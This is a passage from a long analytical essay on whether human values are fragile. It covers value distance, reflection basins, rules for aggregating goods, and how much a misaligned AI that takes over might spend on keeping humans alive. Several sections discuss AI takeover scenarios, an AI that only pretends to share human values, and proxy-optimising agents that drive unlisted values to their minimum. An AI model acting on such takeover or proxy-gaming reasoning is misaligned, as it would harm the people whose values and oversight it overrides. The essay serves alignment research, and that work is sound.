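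Selection strong enough to restore useful curiosity should also remove any curiosity beyond the useful amount, and that surplus is what Yudkowsky wants to save. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get human boredom back. If a civilisation kept composing new music after music had stopped helping it to compete, its concerts would be as much of an overhead as paperclips. Humans may have kept a surplus because a simple liking for new things evolved more easily than an exact calculation of what was worth knowing, but minds with plenty of computing power wouldn't need that shortcut.

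One commenter on lumpenspace's essay questioned whether selection favours intelligence in the first place. Ants are enormously successful without being clever, the commenter noted, and huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might outcompete very smart ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Lumpenspace also says that some findings would count against the essay's thesis, for example that agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments.

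Lumpenspace regards the possibility of an early winner as the crux. A mind with a stupid goal only has to win once, and if it then prevents rivals from arising, selection between minds stops. Lumpenspace answers that even a sole ruler has to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee, all of which take intelligence. But this work need not take up the whole universe. The ruler could use one galaxy in a thousand to invent defences and the other 999 for replays.

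Even if lumpenspace is right about everything, the future might lack much of what humans value. In the essay, lumpenspace concedes that human values are fragile if "value" means the exact continuation of today's morals, but argues that something else could steer the universe towards understanding, agency and beauty. A civilisation that never stopped learning would not replay the same experience forever. It would even satisfy Yudkowsky's rule that novelty should teach new insights, as long as there was something left to learn. But it might contain no friendship or jokes, and possibly nobody who enjoyed the discoveries.

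### Sympathy and consciousness

Millidge applies the same reasoning to kindness. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight one another, so competition produces affection, as well as anger at cheats, which protects cooperation. Moral rules such as the one against stealing are shortcuts that save people from working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. The argument holds only if agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and gain from trade.

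A simple game shows how far this kind of kindness reaches. Two traders each earn 3 in a round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with 0, but the partner will never be honest with that trader again. If d is the chance that there will be another round, a trader who cares only about earnings will stay honest when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

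which means when d is at least one half. Below that, the selfish trader cheats. Someone who cared about the partner's earnings at least two thirds as much as their own would be honest even if they were never going to meet again. Selfish honesty, like useful exploring, lasts only while it pays.

One commenter on *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a LessWrong post of the same talk, wrote that allies who cooperate for strategic reasons will betray each other when the situation changes, and that this isn't real friendship. Another pointed to how humans have treated other animals, which have little bargaining power. Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness and said only that it can, as it did in human evolution. Even if cooperation is a common outcome, it might not include humans.

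Good values may even have built-in disadvantages, which Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, considers the hardest version of the problem. The honest trader who is about to leave town permanently is a small example, since that trader gives up 2 by not cheating.

Competition would restore consciousness only if some useful behaviour required it, because rivals respond to behaviour. Otherwise, consciousness would last only if somebody valued it or if it happened to come with the way descendants were built. Another commenter on Millidge's talk observed that corporations have reputations and make agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

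### How to tell the two kinds of curiosity apart

Instrumental curiosity and a terminal taste for novelty look the same as long as exploring is useful. To tell them apart, one has to make exploring useless and see whether the agent still explores.

The simplest way to test whether an agent values novelty for its own sake is to tell it every payoff in advance. An agent that explores only to find the best option should then pick that option every time. If an agent still tries the others, and gives up some reward to do so, the amount it gives up measures its taste for variety. One could also watch its last choice, when it can no longer use anything it learns. A tourist who loves new places may try another restaurant even on the last night. Or one could offer the agent all the information it would gain by exploring, and see whether it still wanted to explore.

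Habit can spoil these tests. An agent may keep exploring for a while because exploring used to help, just as people keep driving an old route after a faster road opens. If the agent explores less once it has had time to notice the change, the exploring was probably a habit.

People are hard to classify too. Commenting on *In Praise of Boredom*, Hanson suggested that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly as a sign of status. If so, they should lose interest in new things that nobody else will see. Other commenters doubted that such lives are so repetitive, since these people presumably don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema.

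A civilisation that valued discovery for its own sake and one that valued it only for its usefulness might behave alike for a very long time. Both would build telescopes and laboratories and send probes to the nearest stars. They would begin to behave differently only when further research was no longer useful, and by then the second civilisation would have no wish to change its values.

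## What counts as a slight difference in values

Yudkowsky's imaginary minds each differ from us in a single respect, but that difference may not be slight. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects that his examples remove a value entirely. She thinks it is strange to call this fragility, and that it implies little about smaller changes.

### Forgetting the nose

Human faces can seem fragile, because anyone who drew one from a description that left out the nose would produce something that didn't look like a face. But software that learns from photographs almost never makes that mistake. Grace looked at a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist and found almost none with anything obviously wrong, though she did once see a face made of neon green goo.

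Someone listing human values from memory can leave one out entirely, such as boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory can leave out the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now, and that people kept the conclusion that value is fragile after the methods changed. A mind that learns its values from many examples should make milder errors, such as having a slightly different concept of justice or caring a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy. Grace doesn't see why either error would be a disaster, even across the whole cosmos.

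In a more worrying example of hers, an AI might notice how little people do to change the world, infer that they like it as it is, and crush every attempt to improve it. This AI has misinterpreted people's behaviour, rather than forgotten a value the way the child forgot the nose. A single small error in reasoning like this could have enormous and terrible effects.

Grace also doubts that reflection would lead everyone to a single point. People would probably still have somewhat different values after as much reflection as they liked, and even one person might end up with different values depending on accidents such as which book they read first. If so, the values people would reach on reflection fill a region. Putting a mind with values inside that region in charge would be no worse for you, in expectation, than putting some other human in charge. (You might still lose a lot, Grace says,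 if your own ideal future would be far better than anyone else's and you had expected to get a share of it.) So we need to know how close is close enough, which Grace says nobody knows.

The kind of difference also matters. People vary a great deal in how much they care about music, but hardly at all in whether they mind being in agony. A mind could differ from you less than your neighbour does and still fall outside the range of human values, if it differs in a way that humans hardly vary.

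### Close by what measure?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, responded to the earlier version of Grace's argument by saying that "distance" between values has no ready-made definition. He allows that value may be fairly robust if we measure closeness by human concepts. But two descriptions of the good that seem almost the same to us may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and descriptions that are close together there may differ in ways we would find disastrous. Wentworth says we don't know which measure is relevant or how to make it precise, and that many mathematically simple measures do make value fragile.

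Suppose we store a mind's values as a computer program that scores possible futures, and we measure how much two sets of values differ by counting the characters that differ between their programs. Putting a minus sign in front of the score changes one character and produces a mind that wants the worst possible future, while renaming every variable changes thousands of characters without changing the values. Value is extremely fragile by this measure, but that should worry us only if descendants are likely to get their values through random changes to individual characters of code.

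We can measure how much another mind's values differ from ours by comparing the scores we each give to every future, on a common scale from 0 to 1. One measure is the largest gap between our scores for any future. If that gap is at most 0.01 and the mind picks its favourite future, we would score its choice at most 0.02 below our own favourite, because the mind can overrate its favourite by 0.01 and underrate ours by 0.01. Another measure is the share of futures on which we disagree. This share can be one in a billion even when the mind's favourite future is our worst, since we might disagree about that future alone.

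*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves general results of the second kind, but shows only that such ruinous standards exist, not that they are likely. An informal companion piece, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, adds that the worst cases can't occur if the largest gap is small enough. It expresses doubt that anyone could guarantee a gap that small, because a mistake about a few states can change the largest gap drastically.

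Wentworth doubts that we can leave the choice of measure to machine learning, even though it is good at working out which things are alike. He argues that networks learn similarities that help them predict their data, and these may not be the similarities people care about. He expects a vision system with rich enough data to acquire roughly our concept of a tree. He doesn't expect a system to learn our values in the same way, and he thinks we couldn't check whether it had. He compares the problem to building the longest bridge in the world, which an engineer wouldn't do just because earlier bridges of the same design had stayed up.

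Some of this disagreement is about standards of evidence. Grace is guessing what will probably happen, while Wentworth wants something engineers could verify beforehand. It could be true both that learned values will probably be close enough and that nobody should bet the future on it.

### A hill with one steep side

Wentworth has a toy model of how the same distance can be harmless in one direction and costly in another. Imagine the best possible world as the top of a hill. Two numbers, x and y, record how far the actual world is from the top in two different respects, and near the top

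loss = 100x² + y².

If descendants' values shift so that they aim for a point 0.1 away in the x direction, the loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1. A shift of the same size in the y direction loses only 0.01. The shift in y would have to be ten times as large, to y = 1, for the loss to reach 1.

Small errors cause fairly little loss in this model, as Grace would expect. Halving an error divides the loss by four, so even in the high-loss direction a shift of 0.01 causes a loss of only 0.01. The loss also depends on which worlds descendants can reach. If they can't alter x, they can be badly wrong about it without doing any damage.

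The steepness of the hill depends partly on the units, however. If we measure the first respect in units a tenth of the size, so that X = 10x, the formula becomes

loss = X² + y²,

and the two directions look equally safe, although no world has become better or worse. To say which direction is the dangerous one, we need to know what sort of shifts to expect. If upbringing typically moves x by 0.01 and y by 0.1, the two errors cost the same. If it moves both by 0.1, the error in x costs a hundred times as much. The formula can't tell us which of these is true of real families, or of real machines.

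Wentworth says the model has a very long list of problems. One is that it covers only the area around the top of the hill. It treats a change in values as a small movement of the summit, but a mind could agree with us about every world near the summit and wrongly believe there is a higher peak far away. If it heads for that peak, the formula doesn't estimate how much we lose.

### Fragility as a sensitivity

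Alex Turner, another AI researcher, thinks the question "is value fragile?" has no single answer. He treats fragility as how much the outcome's worth changes when the motives of those who shape the future change in given ways, under given dynamics. The dynamics are everything else that turns motives into outcomes, including how hard agents optimise and whether anybody can stop them.

Suppose a mind ranks 1,000 possible futures correctly except for one dreadful future, which it puts at the top. If it always takes its first choice, we get the dreadful future. If it picks at random from its top 100, we get the dreadful future one time in 100, and otherwise one of the best 99. Its values are equally wrong in both cases, but picking at random makes the dreadful future a hundred times less likely.

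Turner's own example is the software that recommends posts and videos. If it had arrived in a society that already managed such technology well, he suggests, people might have given up less of their attention to it, and its flawed aims would have done less harm. People can therefore talk past each other even if they agree on a measure of distance. Someone who expects one AI to take over suddenly will say that value is fragile. Someone who expects gradual change, with time to correct mistakes, will say that it isn't. (Whether the corrections would come fast enough is a separate question.)

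Wentworth would prefer to leave the dynamics out. He says a concept like fragility is useful because we can think about it once and reuse the answer in many scenarios. He would put the differences between scenarios into the measure of distance. In a world run by competing companies, for example, two futures might count as close if the companies made the same profits in both. Value could be very fragile by that measure, because a company might make the same profit whether or not anyone enjoyed working there.

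Both ended up with much the same procedure. They alter the true utility function, find the world that the altered function ranks highest among those the agent can reach, and score that world with the original function. This works for agents that take their first choice, but a mind that picks at random from its top 100 needs an extra step, so Turner's dynamics still matter somewhat.

### Carlsmith's distinctions

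Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to conflate. One is that if two agents would have slightly different values after reflection, a future optimised very hard for one agent's values will be quite poor by the other's. Another is that people with slightly different desires and convictions would still disagree after reflection. A third, empirical claim is that sophisticated agents with mature technology will optimise that hard.

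The usual argument that slightly different values would lead to very different futures is that two standards can agree in ordinary cases and disagree in extreme ones. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander about the trains around San Francisco. Any line from Balboa Park towards West Oakland will get you there, but if you stay on, the Red Line takes you to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. An agent that optimises hard will search far beyond the cases where the two standards agree. If they disagree there, the future it prefers may be no better for us than a random arrangement of matter.

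Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, since it still needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. It doesn't break down for every pair of values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied with a paperclip maximiser's work, though the maximiser won't be satisfied with that agent's work. People who care mainly about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of rocks. And an agent that cares a little about how things go by your standards may set aside enough for you to do well, as long as your wants are modest and it understands what they are.

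An example with two sisters may help show how some of these claims can be true while others are false. One sister wants the greatest total happiness and the other wants the highest average. At the extreme, the first might fill galaxies with people who are only just happy, while the second might prefer a small population in ecstasy, and each would be disappointed by the other's universe. But a few long talks might bring them to agree, and perhaps neither will ever control anything larger than a school. In that case, their slightly different values would diverge under extreme optimisation, but the sisters would converge on reflection and neither would optimise that hard.

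Suppose instead that the sisters differ only in that one cares slightly more about music and the other about painting. They might never resolve this difference, however long they reflected, but each might still love the universe the other would make. If they also have no interest in running a universe, only the claim about reflection is true. Alternatively, they might be ambitious enough to rearrange every star they can reach, but agree about art before they start. If each would have enjoyed the other's universe even without that agreement, only the claim about how hard agents optimise is true.

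The sisters have reason to fear each other's universes if all three claims hold. An AI's case is a little different, because training might give it different values from ours even if all humans would converge. It also doesn't have to reflect on its values. Carlsmith points out that an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, when it would have chosen staples on reflection, makes a mistake by its own standards, but that doesn't help us.

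The more similar two agents' values are, the harder the agents must optimise before they produce different outcomes. Even with little effort, a paperclip maximiser would make very little that humans want, and humans would make very few paperclips. But the sister who wants the greatest total welfare and the one who wants the highest average would produce different outcomes only if they had unusual power or a very wide choice of futures.

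If no difference were too small to matter, the argument would count against humans as well. Carlsmith extends it to your own later self, whom you couldn't trust because you might read a book or fall in love and never have quite the same values again. Most people would find that absurd. To avoid it, they have to accept that some differences are safe even under hard optimisation, that reflection removes many differences, or that nobody will optimise so hard. Carlsmith's best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values. He also says he wouldn't be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great.

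### The broad basin hypothesis

The broad basin hypothesis is that many different starting values lead, through reflection, to much the same values, just as water that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the same lake. If that is right, descendants could start out with quite distorted values and still end up close to ours. Grace makes a different claim, that values near ours may be good enough even if they never get any closer.

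The phrase comes from an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about corrigible AI, which helps people correct it. An AI that only roughly knows what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer wants it to understand those wishes better. This gives it a reason to improve its understanding and to build successors that share the overseer's preferences, so it only has to start close enough.

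*A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a LessWrong post, points out that this only moves the problem to the overseers, who can be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current religion or ideology, admire moral certainty, or surround themselves with advisers who agree with them. They may also make innocent mistakes about new situations, such as which exotic experiences are safe to try. An AI that faithfully served such people would end up with good values only if the people were inside a broad basin. The post adds that such a basin, if it exists, would also help an AI that tried to learn human values directly, so it is not a special advantage of corrigibility.

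A made-up example shows what the edge of a basin might look like. Suppose a civilisation has E moral errors. In each generation it corrects a fifth of them, but its bad judgement also introduces E²/100 new ones:

next E = 0.8E + E²/100.

A civilisation that starts with 10 errors has 9 in the next generation, then about 8, and eventually almost none. One that starts with 30 has 33 in the next generation, then about 37, and keeps getting worse. The edge of the basin is at 20 errors. Both civilisations reflect equally often, but the second gets worse because its errors spoil the judgement it uses to correct them. People who believe in a broad basin think our likely descendants are well below the real equivalent of 20.

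One commenter on the post guessed that the basin is very thin in some dimensions and very thick in others. People who overrate their religion but enjoy hearing arguments against it may well correct themselves, while people who lose interest in such arguments will probably keep whatever other errors they have. The commenter hoped that a mind that looked for mistakes in its own reasoning could remove them faster than it added new ones, because it is harder to go wrong about broad principles of learning than about particular values. This fits rather well with Yudkowsky's original claim that descendants must inherit our metamorals as well as our morals.

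Yudkowsky is less hopeful about minds that start further away, because evidence does not correct a terminal value the way it corrects a belief. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that a mind could hold any of many sets of values consistently and be content with it after reflection. Reflection can restore a missing value only if the mind already cares about something else that favours it, such as having the values its human ancestors would have endorsed.

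*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* describes an AI that aims to learn human values. Such an AI will converge on them by design, provided it starts out aligned enough not to ruin the learning. The range of starting points from which it would converge is called the basin of attraction, and its size is an open question. A mind with slightly wrong values and no wish to check them against anyone else's has no such tendency to converge.

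Another commenter on the broad basin post noted that a helpful AI would change the society in which people grow up, and that those people would then go on correcting the AI. Over many generations, steps that each seemed reasonable at the time might lead to more than one stable outcome. One might be a world in which everybody has an electrode in the pleasure centre of the brain and nobody objects. We would object to that world, but the people in it might also object to ours, so their agreement isn't enough to show that the process went well.

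### A version of the dispute that could be tested

To make the disagreement precise, we have to fix a standard, a source of change and a set of dynamics. For the standard, take the values on reflection of some particular group of people, on MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future. The source of change might be ten generations of ordinary upbringing, or training on a million human judgements. The dynamics specify who controls the future, which futures they can reach and how hard they optimise. Then let

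F(t) = the probability that the future is worth less than t.

For a given source of change and given dynamics, value is fragile at the threshold t if F(t) is more than one half. Whether value counts as fragile therefore depends heavily on t. "Almost nothing of worth" suggests a t of around 0.01. Suppose one mind with values learned from people controlled everything and optimised as hard as it could. Someone who thinks that almost any slight error is fatal should then expect F(0.01) to be close to 1. Grace's guess about learned values suggests that F(0.01) would be low, unless training had produced a mind that only pretended to share our values, which she counts as a separate danger. The two could still agree that F(0.9) is high.

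Nobody can run this test on a galaxy, but researchers have tried some smaller versions with image and language models. One could train a program to predict how much people will like a story, use it to pick the highest-scoring story from 10, from 1,000 and from a million, and ask people to rate the winners. If slight errors are ruinous under hard optimisation, the ratings should eventually fall as the number of stories grows. If the ratings keep rising or level off, the program's predictions are accurate enough for that amount of searching. Training the program on fewer ratings would show how much less accurate its predictions can become before the winners get worse.

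## How separate goods add up to the worth of a future

To score a whole future between 0 and 1, we need a rule for combining the goods in it. If descendants do well at friendship and badly at art, the choice of rule can affect the score more than the details of either good.

Suppose there are ten goods, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (as good as it could be). We could average the scores, multiply them, or take their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product.

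| Future | Average | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten goods at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Nine goods at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Nine goods at 1, one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

If a future's worth is the average of ten equally weighted goods, losing one completely removes a tenth of that worth. If it is their product, losing one good makes the future worthless, and small shortfalls also compound. Under the geometric mean, losing one good still makes the future worthless, but small shortfalls reduce its worth only slightly. Yudkowsky's modest claim, that there are a few goods whose loss alone would be fatal, therefore requires only something like the geometric mean. The broader claim, that almost any small change would be ruinous, requires many small shortfalls that compound.

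The product and the geometric mean always rank futures in the same order, but the choice between them matters because MacAskill and Moorhouse define a future's score by the gamble you would swap it for. Someone who multiplies should give up a world with all ten goods at 0.9 for a 36% chance of a perfect world and a 64% chance of extinction, but you could think every good on the list indispensable and still refuse that gamble.

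### Reasons to add and reasons to multiply

MacAskill and Moorhouse favour multiplying, at least as a rough model. In their example, someone's life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain. This person's wellbeing may be much closer to that of a typical person than to that of the people with the best lives. One problem therefore causes a large loss, but a typical life is far from worthless, so the example doesn't support a score near zero. They also point out that wealth seems to depend on many factors multiplied together. This is weaker evidence, because skill and luck are causes of wealth, whereas friendship and art are things people value for their own sake.

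In one toy model, a future has several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and its worth is their product. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected worth is only 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48, and about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much. If a future's worth is instead the average of its five factors, about 69% of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

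The expected product is so low largely because the factors are assumed to be independent. If all five always had the same value, it would be 1/6, more than five times as high. Real goods probably fall between these two cases, since people who care about each other's freedom usually care about each other's health too.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Negative factors wouldn't fix this, because a future with both misery and injustice at −0.5 would score +0.25. The critique also notes that with hundreds of factors, an average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. But the number of factors depends partly on how we divide up the goods. If we split friendship, scored at 0.9, into old friends and new friends, each at 0.9, the product falls by a tenth even though people's friendships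 haven't changed.

Different ethical views support different rules. A classical utilitarian adds up pleasure and subtracts pain across everyone who ever lives, and a piece of knowledge or beauty counts only for the pleasure it brings. Yet this sum can also be written as a product:

total = number of lives × average length × average wellbeing per year.

A view can add value across people but multiply it across the features of a civilisation. If feeling is one of those features, a civilisation of beings who feel nothing scores zero, however many of them there are.

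People who think that knowledge, friendship and freedom are each good in themselves can add their values, and then a future with nine goods out of ten is still a good one. If they think these goods depend on one another, as the parts of Moore's organic unities do, they have reason to multiply instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world of happy, free clones, which has no diversity, and a world of diverse, happy drones engineered for their work, which has no autonomy. Both seem to fall well short of the ideal, though it is hard to say that either is worth nothing.

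A mixed rule fits the reactions to Yudkowsky's thought experiments better than a pure sum or a pure product. We might multiply together consciousness, sympathy and novelty, the three qualities he considers most important, and then multiply the result by the average of seven lesser goods. Losing humour, one of the seven, would then reduce the future's worth by a seventh, while a future without consciousness would be worth nothing.

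### How much of a good thing is enough

Descendants might also keep all our values but give them very little room. Let r be the share of resources that they spend on things we value, and suppose everything else they make is neither good nor bad by our standards. On a linear view, worth is proportional to r, so descendants who spend 1% of resources on what we value keep 1% of the worth. On a saturating view, each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. For example, if

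worth = r/(r + 0.001),

then descendants who spend 1% keep about 91% of the worth.

The constant 0.001 is the share of resources that gives half of the maximum worth. On this view, 1% of the resources keeps most of the worth, but a millionth keeps only about 0.1%. We therefore have to decide where the halfway point is before we can say that a tiny share would be enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in or near our solar system. These people are wonderfully happy, at peace, and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, while animals and digital minds suffer very little. If this future is half as good as the best possible one, the constant would be about 10⁻²² rather than 0.001, because there are about 10²² stars within reach. A billionth of all resources would then bring the worth extremely close to 1. On a linear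 view, even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve just one 20-billionth of what was possible.

The case for the linear view is that happy people in a second galaxy are just as happy as those in the first, and it's hard to see why their lives should count for less because the others exist. The case against it is that it implies reckless gambles are worth taking, such as choosing a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over the certainty of the common-sense utopia. Anyone who thinks the billionth replay of the best experience adds nothing already accepts one sort of saturation, but only for copies, so a billion galaxies full of different lives might still be a billion times as good as one.

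### Fussy and easygoing views

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They consider the ways the future could go if humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. A moral view is fussy if it counts very few of these futures, say less than 1%, as mostly great. The more of them it counts as mostly great, the more easygoing it is.

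On linear views, a future comes close to the best possible only if people use most of the reachable universe, and probably only if they also use it in the right way. If the best use of a star is a thousand times as good as a pleasant one, descendants who fill every galaxy with pleasant lives achieve only a thousandth of the possible value. As evidence that some experiences are far better than others, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey in which over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of two is far less than a thousand, so the argument depends mainly on what much more complex minds might be able to feel.

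Most saturating views are fussy too, although they look more easygoing. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly. The curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so the view behaves like a linear one. We could avoid this by applying the limit to the difference our own civilisation makes, but such a view can rank a gamble above one that is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness.

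Bad things cause another problem. Measure goods g and bads b in star systems, and let v(x) = x/(1 + x) for goods, with the same curve upside down for bads. Suppose descendants fill 10²² star systems with good lives and one with misery. We could work out the value of the goods and bads separately and then add them:

v(10²²) + v(−1) ≈ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Or we could subtract the bads from the goods before applying the curve:

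v(10²² − 1) ≈ 1.

On the separate method, the future loses half its value if one star system in 10²² is miserable. Only the joint method is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel some larger number of happy galaxies, the total is no better than extinction, yet adding a utopia around one star makes that future mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that few views are easygoing and that those few are rather implausible.

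The argument that few views are easygoing is persuasive, but it supports the fragility of value less than it might seem to. On a fussy view, most futures would score low even if descendants had exactly the values people have now, because hardly anyone today wants to fill galaxies with the best possible experiences. In such cases, changed values aren't the reason the future is worth less, and some changes would make it worth more.

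People who can't decide between these views might average their scores. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on each of two others. With equal confidence in each view, the average is 0.53. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views, which MacAskill and Moorhouse regard as arbitrary. If the difference is far larger on the linear view, that view should have more influence on the average.

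### Whether faint kindness would be enough

If a tiny share of resources can be worth a lot, then descendants who cared about us only slightly might still leave us a good future. Most of the debate about this concerns an AI that takes over the world. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay such an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

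Paul Christiano thinks an AI might well be willing to pay this. By kindness he means helping weak agents get what they want, and he thinks humans would together spend far more than a millionth of their resources on it. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. A mind with many jumbled preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and there is almost no selection pressure against kindness that costs so little. (Christiano still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, partly because of the fighting it might involve.)

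Nate Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that an AI would satisfy them in the right way. He guesses that if humans met a young alien species, we would teach them the meaning of friendship instead of granting their wishes. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still bring about a bad future. It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

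Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's other preferences would distort a small preference for kindness. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to alter them. Giving an AI some of our values is therefore different from giving it all of them at a low weight. The formula r/(r + 0.001) assumes the second case, in which descendants spend the share r on things we actually value.

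Christiano replied that when people try to help someone who turns out to hate it, they usually try something else. An AI wouldn't need a theory of what humans would want on reflection to discover that they didn't want to be killed. This seems right about killing, but less reassuring about slow changes. Soares worries that people might agree to each step and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them, rather than kill them.

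There is also a gap between caring slightly about something and spending a slight share of your resources on it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post explains this with fruit. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and don't care about variety, you won't fill 1% of your pantry with apples. You will buy only peaches. Let a and b be the weights an AI gives to human welfare and to its own projects, and r the share it spends on humans. If it maximises

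a × r + b × (1 − r),

it spends nothing on humans whenever b is larger than a. If instead it maximises

a × log r + b × log(1 − r),

it spends the share a/(a + b), which with the weights from the fruit example is about 1%. Faint kindness reliably buys a faint share only if the AI's returns diminish in roughly this way, or if its kindness works differently from its other goals.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different sort of kindness, a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That may be true of humans, but it is hard to know whether training would produce the same restraint in an AI. Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources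 on keeping humans alive.

A reader of the Redwood Research version illustrates how little humanity might gain from such restraint by imagining an AI that counts each human it kills as −1, a star that humans use as +10 and a star it uses itself as +1,000. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But it would never give humanity a star that people didn't need to stay alive, because it would lose 990 each time. The reader thinks this outcome very unlikely, but the example shows that an AI can care enough about people to let them live without caring enough to give them anything more.

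The worth of this outcome depends on how value grows with quantity. On a linear view, humanity would have lost nearly everything. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and say that confining people to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if they were happy. If value instead follows a curve that reaches half its maximum at one good star system, a happy and free humanity around one star would be worth about half of the best possible future, but only if the AI's own projects contain almost no suffering. A single star system of misery would bring the total down to zero, whether we subtracted the misery from the good before or after applying the curve.

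### A small share of the best

A future with a low score could still be wonderful to live in. MacAskill thinks the difference between the present world and the common-sense utopia may be very small compared with the difference between that utopia and the best we could achieve. Measuring futures as a share of the best is still useful because it shows how much is left to gain. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future is worth 0.1 if it does. Removing all risk of extinction would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value. Raising the value of the surviving futures from 0.1 to 1 would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

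This measure also counts losses that nobody notices. Descendants could engineer themselves to be satisfied with mediocre lives, and surveys of their happiness would not show that anything was missing. Even without such engineering, people who were never born can't object, so the living might not notice that their society was much smaller than it could have been.

The problem with scoring a future against the best one achievable is that its score then depends on things outside that future. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in about the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, this discovery lowered the score of a utopia around one star by a factor of over a billion, although nobody in it would have been any worse off. Moorhouse warns against thinking of futures with tiny scores as barren, because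 all the joy, freedom and discovery in them would be real.

We can avoid this with an absolute yardstick, which judges a future by what it contains and what it would be like to live there. We could compare it with the present world, or ask whether well-informed people would be glad to move there. This suits Yudkowsky's claim better, since how dull a future is doesn't depend on how many galaxies there are. But intuitions about how good a future would be are also unreliable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that an attractive future seems close to ideal partly because we don't yet live in it. Once there, we would get used to it and notice what was still missing.

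MacAskill doesn't think the share-of-the-best yardstick commits anyone to a particular utopia. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that past utopias usually soon came to look dystopian, and proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that is on track to reach at least 90% of the best possible value. People using either yardstick could want many of the same things in the meantime, such as peace, freedom and time to think. They might disagree only after reaching the common-sense utopia, if they had to decide whether to risk it for something better.

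## Mathematical models of slightly wrong values

We can score a future with a rule for adding up goods, but to predict which future we would get, we need a model of an agent who chooses by a slightly different rule. Several researchers have built mathematical models of such agents. The agent's rule is a proxy, a standard pursued in place of the true one that differs from it in some respect. Most of the models come from AI research, so the agent is a machine and the true standard is its designers' values. The same mathematics would apply if the agents were our descendants.

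### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the kind of mistake Yudkowsky imagined, where a mind has most human values but lacks the rest. They describe the world as a list of numbers, called attributes, that measure the things people care about. More of any attribute is better but uses more of a shared stock of resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent pursues a proxy goal that depends on only some of the attributes.

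They prove that if the agent's changes to the world settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without losing anything it cares about, then use the freed resources for something it does care about, so the state wouldn't be final. The agent would do this even if it didn't dislike the missing attribute, because it wants the resources.

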